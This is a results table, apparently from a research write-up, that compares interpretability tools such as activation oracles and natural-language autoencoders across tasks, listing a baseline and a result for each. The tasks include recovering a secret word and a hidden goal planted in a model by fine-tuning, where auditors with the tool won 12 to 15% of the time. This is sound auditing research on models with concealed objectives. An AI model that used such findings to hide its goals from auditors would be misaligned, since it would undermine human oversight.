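|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about familiar subjects | The subject's name and general knowledge | Text reader; reader of rebuilt text | LIT tied with the text reader on Llama and trailed it on Ministral |
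| Facts about invented people | What the target learned in fine-tuning | Shuffled attributes; the target before fine-tuning; always giving the most common answer | LIT scored at most 10% on shuffled attributes; oracles scored about 14% on open-weight models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| Describing or naming an invented person | Facts that either model may have learned | Training only one of the two models on the facts | Verbalizers without the facts almost always failed |
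| Secret word | The target's fine-tuned weights | Identical text for every word; 1-in-20 guessing | Oracles were right 17 to 65% of the time, depending on the model and answer format |
| Hidden goal | The target's fine-tuned weights | Auditor without the tool; verbalizer built from an ordinary model | Auditors won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one |
| Reasoning in progress | The target's computation, which the text often reveals | Text reader; same words after different reasoning | About 5% of oracle answers on backtracking were correct, specific and not obvious from the text |
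| A model's own short reply | The model's habits and computation | Another model, ideally a near-copy | Trained models beat a different model by 13 to 17 points |
| Effect of editing a prompt | The target's behavior on another prompt | Transcript reader; another model with the same training | Activation tools added nothing in CHIVE; models had a self-advantage with planted hints |
| Author's age, period or native language | Inference from the text | Weak and strong text readers; a describer trained on text | Descriptions helped Qwen3-8B, but Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone |
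| Injected concept | The vector added to the activations | Same text without the vector | Oracles and NLAs could report the concept; models often noticed an injection without identifying it |
| Accurate description of the input | The text | Separate score for vagueness | Penalizing errors throughout training made descriptions vaguer |
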